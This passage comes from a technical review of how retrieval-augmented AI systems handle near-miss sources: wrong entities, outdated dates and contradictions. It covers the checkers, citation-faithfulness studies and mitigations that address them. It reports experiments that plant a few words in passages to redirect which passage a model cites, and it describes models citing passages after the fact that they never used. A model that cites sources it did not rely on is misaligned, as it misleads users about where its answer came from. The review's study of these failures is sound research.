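The two *noise sensitivity* scores can reveal blending, but the usual faithfulness score can hide it. Retrieved chunks support eight of the ten claims, so faithfulness is 80%, even though three of those eight claims are wrong. If the model replaced its invented claim with another claim from the wrong document, faithfulness would rise to 90%.

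To test RAGChecker, people compared 280 pairs of answers for correctness, completeness and overall quality. Its scores matched their preferences significantly better than earlier measures did. The test doesn't show how accurately RAGChecker's noise sensitivity score identifies claims from the wrong document, because nobody labelled those claims separately.

The score also depends on a complete reference answer. Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, gives an example answer with three claims about the Life Insurance Corporation of India. The reference doesn't mention one of them, that the company contributes to the country's financial stability, so that claim counts as incorrect and the score is 1/3. But the claim could well be true. The method is also limited to test questions, because live questions have no reference answer.

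### The right person or thing

The automatic version of D-FActScore uses a language model to group the claims and check them against the chosen page. Its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores on the 300 biographies that people also scored. It also estimated, to within 0.1, the average number of people each biography seemed to describe.

The automated evaluation was too lenient: it gave Llama's biographies 86.4%, while human annotators gave them 78.4%. It also found a gap of only 8.9 points between the two measures, compared with 16.4 in the human evaluation. It is therefore more useful for comparing models than for approving a single biography.

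The method also needs a source that already separates people who share a name, as Wikipedia does with its titled pages. On the open web, the checker would first have to work out which pages are about which person. The entity-attribution check described earlier similarly detects evidence about a different drug.

### The right date

A checker that looks for support can miss a wrong date even when the passage contradicts it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that models had answered with a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the questions again.

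Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original number in 35 answers, although it no longer appeared in any passage the model cited for it. A standard support checker should have given these claims low scores, but their average was 0.329, higher than the 0.214 average for claims that followed the altered passages.

The checker probably gave too little weight to the number. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but that can't be the explanation here, because the cited passages no longer agreed. Searching the cited passage for the number would have worked much better in this test, since the number appeared there for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the others.

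A number search can't catch an outdated policy, however, because the old number is in the old document. The reviewer has to check separately whether the evidence covers the period in question. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can help by splitting a question into smaller ones, or *facets*, and labelling those that concern time.

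The model answers each facet from the passages alone, from the passages and its own knowledge, and without any passages. Comparing the three answers puts each facet in one of five categories. The table shows the results for three models on 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA:

| Category | What happened | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
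| Misalignment | The passages were on topic but didn't support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Overridden | The model succeeded only when it could use its own knowledge | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | The passages corrected the model | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three answers were right | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Of the medical facets about time, 44.4% failed, which a single score for the whole answer would not have shown. On HotpotQA, the figure was 9.9%.

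These figures describe the question-answering systems, not the accuracy of the tracing, and some of the labels may be wrong. All three models used the same search method, so their failure rates should have been similar, but on the medical questions they ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3 8B to 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The labels therefore seem to depend partly on how each model responds.

Elchafei and colleagues conclude from the "overridden" category that models often ignore good evidence, but some of the 28.4% and 42.3% in that category may be cases where the search returned similar text without the answer. In one of their examples, the question was which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl. The best passage had a similarity of 0.82 to the question but didn't support the answer. When the model could use only the passages, it was right to decline to answer from this near miss.

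### Support and contradiction

Most support checks look only for evidence for a claim. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, eTracer, that also looks for evidence against it. The model compares every sentence in an answer with every sentence in the sources and labels each pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for neither. In the earlier example of a shop's returns policy, the answer "You have 30 days" would get +1 from the old policy and −1 from the new one. A support-only check would pass the answer because the old policy supports it.

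Recall is the share of contradictions that were found, and precision is the share of contradiction labels that were correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged here over support and contradiction.

| Checker | Contradiction recall | Contradiction precision | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTracer | 87.8% | 90.6% | 82.4 |
| eTracer's base model, one pair at a time | 66.4% | 74.1% | 71.2 |
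| Qwen3-235B, seven examples | 81.9% | 89.5% | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 65.0% | 87.3% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 48.6% | 91.0% | 70.5 |

eTracer has only 395 million parameters but does about as well overall as Qwen3-235B, which is roughly 600 times larger. Much of its advantage comes from processing all the sentences together, which lets it compare a supporting sentence with a contradicting one that has similar wording.

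The test may not represent ordinary documents well, because annotators wrote all but 94 of its 3,340 contradictions. Only 24 of those 94 natural contradictions were in the test set. eTracer found 18 of them, while the version that processes one pair at a time found one.

eTracer can find a contradiction only if the search has returned the contradicting document. Its labels also don't show which of two conflicting documents is in force. Chu and colleagues list replaced and deprecated sources as future work.

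### Correct and faithful citations

A cited document can support a claim even if the model never used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the claim, and *faithful* if, in addition, the document was in the model's context and had a causal effect on the claim. This definition is stricter than that of the faithfulness score above, which measures only support.

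Suppose a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. If the passage states the capital, the citation is correct because it supports the claim, but not faithful because the model didn't use it to produce the answer. If the passage praises Berlin's nightlife, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. Post-rationalization matters for near misses because a model that chooses citations by matching words can easily choose a passage about the wrong thing.

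Researchers added short phrases from a model's answer to passages that didn't support it, to test whether the model would cite them. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model, Command R+, then cited that passage for the actor's role. Overall, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates exclude answers in which the original phrase didn't reappear.

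In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that used the same passages without the planted words. In one case, adding four words to the plot summary of a Batman episode moved the citation for Heath Ledger's role as the Joker from the article about him to that summary.

For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words attracted the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as one in seven, though pooling the three sets gives 12.9%, closer to one in eight. The rate may be lower than the earlier 57% because the prompt allowed only one citation per sentence, whereas Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and so could add a citation without dropping another. The difference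 in models may also have contributed.

Neither experiment proves that the original citation was unfaithful, because a system that cites a passage after the words are planted in it could be clumsily trying to follow the instruction to use the passages. The control does show that very little text can change which passage the system cites.

Training a model to find right answers didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents built on the same Qwen model. Two performed indistinguishably from the original model, and the third was 3 points worse on the web texts.

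Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citation depends on word matching. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, copied internal states in Llama 3.1 8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. A passage about the right country but the wrong year would still match on the name.

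### Removing or replacing a passage

A more direct way to find out whether a passage affected an answer is to change it and run the model again. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, did this by removing one of five retrieved passages, replacing it with a passage that didn't support the answer, or adding a second copy. They usually chose a passage that the model reported using. The table shows the share of correct answers on HotpotQA:

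| Model | Original passages | One removed | One replaced | One duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

In a separate test, Qwen3's accuracy was 22% without any passages, so the passages clearly mattered. A reviewer could likewise remove a suspected near-miss source and check whether the doubtful claim disappears. But Jain and Vedam mostly removed useful passages, so their results don't show how reliably this would work.

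If removing a passage leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't prove the model ignored the passage, because another passage may contain the same information. In 7 of 51 questions with two supporting passages, removing either one alone didn't make the answer worse, but removing both did. Testing five passages one at a time takes five extra runs, and testing every pair takes another ten.

Replacing a fact is more informative than removing a passage, because the old and new values lead to different answers. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the date change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it had relied on the original passage, so the higher figures probably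 overstate the problem.

They then tried to identify which claims came from memory without altering the passages. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.54–0.67 |
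| Compare the model's predictions for the number with and without the passages | 0.70–0.88 |

Even with the best method, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory. The method mainly detects whether a model can produce a claim from memory, which doesn't always mean that it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but when given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

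### Can a language model be the judge?

Several of these methods use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and its verdict depends on how much of the passage it receives. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared ordinary RAG with a wiki that a language model had written from the same documents. The judging model first rated 18.9% of RAG's cited claims and 40.2% of the wiki's as supported. But the scoring program had cut off the passages for 128 of the 132 RAG claims and for none of the wiki's. With the full passages, 57 of the RAG verdicts changed and RAG moved ahead, with 53.8% of its claims rated as supported compared with 41.5% of the wiki's.

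Repeating the test with the shortened passages changed 19 of the 132 verdicts, so the judge was also somewhat inconsistent. The results in *The Distracting Effect* suggested that a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it checks.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a system can raise its factuality score by returning empty or vague answers. A simple comparison of wording can replace the judge, but in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), measures of similarity to a reference answer favoured models that answered from memory instead of from the retrieved text.

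### What human review costs

People also miss contradictions, even when they can see the evidence. Chu and colleagues asked 30 people to decide whether to accept 35 sentences from RAG answers. The sources contradicted 20 of them, and the table shows how often participants rejected those 20.

| What participants saw | Contradicted sentences rejected |
|---|---|
| Answer and full sources | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences highlighted | 23.4% |
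| Supporting and contradicting sentences highlighted | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the support may have made participants less careful, but the drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be due to chance. The highlights came from human labels, so they were more accurate than an automatic tool's would be. Even so, participants accepted nearly half of the contradicted sentences when the contradiction was marked in red.

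The median participant took about 38 minutes and received £10, or about 65 seconds and 29p per sentence. At that rate, reviewing a ten-sentence answer would take 11 minutes and cost just under £3. The participants came from an online recruitment platform. Lawyers or doctors working in their own field might catch more but would cost far more.

People find it even harder to judge whether a model used a passage. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed in only 75% to 81% of cases. When a model repeated a false passage while objecting to it, the annotators often thought the answer came from the model's memory.

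### What these checks miss

All of these methods can pass an answer that links true claims in a false way. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. D-FActScore checks the two facts, which are true, but not the false causal link between them. A less obvious error could link a drug trial to a later, unrelated recovery.

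They also don't test whether a rule applies to the user's circumstances. In the earlier example of the 30-day appeal deadline, a checker would need to know both the exception for federal agencies and who the opponent was.

These checks can also miss a source's genre. The style and image judges described earlier can detect some modern wording and objects in historical work, but they don't identify jokes. Google's answer about eating rocks matched its satirical source, so a support check would have passed it.

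## What keeps near-miss material out of answers?

Some near misses are easiest to stop before the search returns them, using summary-augmented chunking and version labels. For those that still get through, a system can drop the suspect passage, decline to answer, or change how the model reads and weighs the passages it receives.

### Scoring passages first

The simplest filter uses a language model to rate each retrieved passage and keeps only the best ones. Some systems also repeat the ratings, add further checks or take a vote over several answers. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these extra steps help. They gave every method the same questions, passages, answering model and amount of prompt space.

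The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when it is given at most three passages. CONFLICTS is the set of disagreeing search results that Cattan and colleagues collected, and RAMDocs mixes documents about namesakes with false documents. The model-call counts assume ten candidate passages per question.

| Method | Model calls | CONFLICTS | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 56.1% | 16.4% |
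| One relevance rating per passage | 11 | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| Three quality ratings per passage, averaged | 31 | 64.1% | 18.4% |
| Relevance, consistency and conflict checks | 22 | 65.8% | 18.6% |
| Vote over three answers | 3 | 56.1% | 16.4% |

None of the methods that use more computation was reliably better than a single relevance rating. With a limit of five passages, the relevance rating lowered Mistral-7B's score on CONFLICTS from 65.8% to 63.7%, although it raised the average score across five models. A small reranker that needs no language model call reached 68.4% in the same test.

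Lee and colleagues also varied the kind of wrong passage. They took 500 trivia questions with up to five passages of real evidence each and added five wrong ones:

| Added passages | No filter | One relevance rating | One quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert a plausible wrong answer | 41.6% | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Come from other questions | 71.4% | 78.2% | 77.2% |

Passages from other questions were easy to tell from real evidence, and filtering raised the share of real evidence among the selected passages from under half to about three quarters. Passages with a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out. Filtering still raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but the best result was far below the unfiltered score with passages from other questions. A near miss is often relevant to the question, so a relevance rating gives the model little reason to reject it. That may be why a general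 question about quality worked better here.

The benefit also depends on how many passages fit in the prompt. On CONFLICTS, relevance ratings added 11.4 points to Llama-3.1-70B's score and 7.6 to Mistral-7B's when only three passages fit. With room for ten, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 1.3 points, because nearly every set of search results fit in full and the ratings only changed the order. A system with a long prompt therefore gains little from ranking passages unless it also leaves some out.

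### Sending fewer passages

In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) tested a model on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two, three or four passages. They gave the model every passage it needed, then added distractors. One distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-passage questions, 13.5% on three-passage questions and 14.4% on four-passage questions. A second distractor lowered it further.

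The obvious remedy is to send only as many passages as the question needs. Iratni and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict that number from the question alone. The table shows how often answers on MuSiQue exactly matched the reference, with the same retriever and reranker throughout:

| Passages sent to the model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Top five | 17.7% |
| Predicted number, from the top of the ranking | 16.2% |
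| Predicted number, selected by a language model from the top five | 19.9% |
| Number and passages both selected by a language model | 17.1% |

Cutting the list short made answers worse mainly because it removed right passages along with wrong ones, not because of the classifier's mistakes. In a test with plain embedding search, answers scored 12.8% even with the correct number of passages, compared with 14.1% with a fixed five. When the researchers guaranteed that the right passages came first, answers scored 53.5% with the predicted number and 48.1% with a fixed five. The quality of a shorter list depends on the ranking, and near misses tend to rank high.

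The answering model was Flan-T5-XL, which dates from 2022, so the 26% loss probably overstates the damage to current models.

### Refusing when passages disagree

If a system can't tell which passage is wrong, it can decline to answer. *Sieve and Sage* splits this decision between two models. The Sieve is a classifier with 149 million parameters that processes the question and five retrieved passages together. If it estimates at least a 50% chance that the set contains misleading evidence, the system declines to answer. Otherwise the passages go to the Sage, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to answer or to abstain when the evidence is missing.

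The researchers tested an ordinary language model on 57 questions from MedQA, a medical dataset. With a sound set of passages, it answered 20 correctly (35.09%). When they altered one document so that it conflicted with the right answer, the model answered only 13 correctly (22.81%). With a document that denied the right answer, it answered 28 correctly (49.12%), probably because the denial still contained the right words.

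The Sieve was trained on only 814 sets of passages, about half of which contained a conflict. It also learned to detect denials and passages about a different subject, which weren't in its training data. The next table compares the full system with DTA-chatQA, a single model trained to both answer and abstain, on all 491 MedQA questions. The first and last rows are derived from the reported rates.

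| Outcome | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong response | 319 | 140 |
| Correct refusal | 108 | 289 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 10 | 16 |

The system avoided 179 wrong responses but lost 8 right answers. It was also 35% faster, since the Sieve often made the larger model unnecessary. But it didn't read the evidence any better than DTA-chatQA. On the 116 questions it was supposed to answer, it gave about 54 wrong answers, compared with 52 for DTA-chatQA.

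The scoring also favors refusals. In 216 of the 491 questions, the passages included the right answer alongside a misleading one, and the test counted a refusal as correct, though a user might have preferred the answer. The researchers therefore tried a recovery step that removes each of the five documents in turn and runs the Sieve again on the rest. On general questions that the Sieve had flagged, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% in one dataset and from 38.0% to 94.3% in another. But if two of the documents were near misses, removing one at a time would always leave at least one in the set.

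A more serious gap is that the study's categories don't cover a search that returns only a misleading passage, such as the wrong company's contract. A "distracted" set must also contain the right passage, and an "unanswerable" set contains nothing misleading. When the search returns only the wrong contract, the Sieve has no disagreement to detect, and the contract seems to answer the question. The Sieve is also sensitive to the number of passages. On one dataset, the system's accuracy fell from 79.6% with five passages to 66.8% with seven.

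### Training on altered passages

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned models on distracting passages that mostly came from searches. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, had a language model write them instead:

1. Start with a question, its answer and the passage that contains the answer.
2. Find the names, places and dates in the passage that matter most for the question.
3. Make the question more open, so that more than one passage could plausibly answer it.
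4. Write a copy of the passage in the same style, but with those names, places or dates changed.
5. Have a model rate the copy from 1 to 5 for how relevant and confusing it is, and try again, up to five times, until it scores at least 4.

This produces near misses of entity, place and date almost by definition. But in step 3, the new question may lose the detail that separates the two passages. Then only the user's own date or location can show which one is right.

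Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 2,589 of these examples and 7,753 others that taught it to plan its reasoning before answering. Its factuality score, the share of accurate answers minus the share of hallucinated ones, rose from 78.4% to 83.8%, averaged over 12 benchmarks.

Only part of this gain came from the distractors. On CRAG, a benchmark of questions with web pages, the score was 34.2% before training, 36.1% with the distractor examples alone, 37.0% with the planning examples alone and 39.2% with both. Training also lowered the score from 83% to 71% on FinQA, which tests calculations from financial reports, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA. These two tests had only 100 questions each, so the smaller drop could be chance.

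Every distractor example included the right passage, so the model practised choosing between two sources but not rejecting the only one it had.

### Choosing a source token by token

Contrastive decoding, which CoDA uses against overshadowing, can also change how a model uses retrieved text. A common version compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, then boosts the tokens that the passages make more likely. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that this can backfire. If a passage contains a wrong date, the method may boost that date.

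Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the documents with one another instead. Their method works in five steps:

1. Before the answer begins, ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The document's confidence, q, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
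2. For every token of the answer, run the model on all the documents together and on each document alone.
3. For each single document, calculate c = 1 − H. H measures how widely the model's prediction is spread over its ten likeliest tokens, so a clear prediction has a high c.
4. Add the two to get s = q + c, and find the documents with the highest and lowest s.
5. Adjust the score of every candidate token, and choose the highest:

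score = score from all documents + ε × (score from best document − score from worst document)

The weight ε is the gap between the highest and lowest s, up to a maximum of 1.

In the earlier example of the shop that extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days, suppose the search returns both policies and a notice about parking. With invented numbers, s might be 0.35 for the new policy, 0.20 for the old one and −1.05 for the parking notice. The gap is 1.40, so ε is 1:

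| Next token | All documents | New policy alone | Parking notice alone | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

The method corrects the answer here only because the new policy happened to have a slightly higher s. Both policies contain enough information to answer the question, and the calculation does not depend on which one is in force. If the old policy had had the higher s, the method would have strengthened the wrong answer.

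Li and colleagues built DRQA, a test with this kind of conflict. It has 568 questions about invented company facts that no model could have learned in training. In each set of five documents, one gives the current answer, one gives a false answer, one gives an outdated answer and two don't answer the question. The outdated document reads as if it were current and has no label such as "archived". Only its date and the earlier period its figure refers to show its age.

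| Model | Five documents, usual | Five documents, new method | Ten documents, usual | Ten documents, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.2% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method helped every model, but a random choice among the three competing answers in a set of five would be right a third of the time. The judge scored only the first sentence, which had to commit to an answer, so some of the gain may come from more decisive answers. In one example, the usual method's answer began by noting that the documents disagreed about a date, and the judge marked it wrong, while the new method gave the right answer. A user with contradictory documents might prefer the warning.

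The test also provides little evidence about outdated documents in particular. The results don't separate them from false ones, and the models didn't receive the date field. In the sets of ten, at least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents included their own date in the text, but none of the correct documents did, so the models couldn't find the newest by comparing dates.

Most of the benefit came from step 1. Using q alone gave almost the same accuracy on DRQA, while using c alone lowered it by 4.6 to 6.3 points with the smallest model. On ordinary benchmarks, the gains were often below one point. The method took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as usual with five documents and up to 2.5 times with ten. It also needs the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

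### Keeping sources labelled and apart

Another approach tracks the source of each claim. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this for conflicts between retrieved text and the model's memory. The model first writes a passage about the question from memory, or nothing if its confidence is low. The system labels that passage as memory and the others as retrieved. The model then groups the passages that agree, sets aside the irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable answer.

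When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrongly answered Zachary Levi from memory. Four retrieved documents supported Jason Lee, so the model chose him.

Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy across four sets of questions from 55.5% to 61.7% and increased token use by less than 5%. When the model gave different answers with and without retrieval and one was right, Astute RAG chose the right one about 80% of the time.

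The labels themselves contributed little. Without them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 58.6%, and it rose on one of the four sets. This isn't surprising, since the labels separate memory from search results but don't separate one company's contract from another's. A weakness of grouping, Huang notes, is that several retrieved passages may be copies of one article, so their agreement isn't independent support.

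Astute RAG also looks for a single answer, which is a mistake when a question fits several people. On questions about namesakes, it scored 46.8% with Llama 3.3 70B, below the 54.2% that the same model reached with all the documents in one prompt. MADAM-RAG, the system from Wang and colleagues that gives each document to a separate copy of the model, scored 11.4 points higher than Astute RAG. It keeps the namesakes apart, but it needs a model call for every document in each of up to three rounds.

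### What each method can catch

Few of these studies report results by type of near miss, so the table relies partly on how each method works.

| Method | Can catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rating | Passages that don't address the question | Plausible answers from the wrong source | One call per passage |
| Fewer passages | Surplus lookalikes | Lookalikes that rank high | Lost evidence |
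| Sieve and Sage | Contradictions between passages | A near miss on its own | Lost answers |
| PrismRAG | Changed names, places and dates | A near miss on its own | Fine-tuning a large model |
| Dual-confidence decoding | Documents without an answer | Outdated or false documents that give one | Up to 2.5 times the running time |
| Astute RAG | Conflicts with well-known facts | Errors about private documents | Under 5% more tokens |
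| MADAM-RAG | Merged namesakes | False documents that look credible | Many calls per question |

None of these methods specifically checks genre or jurisdiction. The satirical article about eating rocks would probably get a high relevance rating, and another state's minimum wage law could pass as a complete answer.

Filtering, dual-confidence decoding and refusal differ in what happens after a wrong decision. If a filter discards the right passage, the model can't recover it, and a near miss may take its place. Dual-confidence decoding keeps every document in the prompt, so a misjudged one can still influence the answer. For questions about a contract or a drug dose, a mistaken refusal is usually the better error, because the user gets no answer but knows that something is missing and can look for it.

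It is unclear how much these gains carry over to stronger models. The filtering study tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and the decoding study up to 14 billion, while Astute RAG's best results came from leading models of 2024. Among the models tested, the benefit doesn't consistently shrink with size. With room for three passages, filtering helped Llama-3.1-70B more than Mistral-7B, and Astute RAG added 5.2 points for the 128-billion-parameter Mistral-Large but only 3.0 for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. With ten documents, however, the gain from dual-confidence decoding fell from 4.8 points for the smallest model to 1.4 for the largest.
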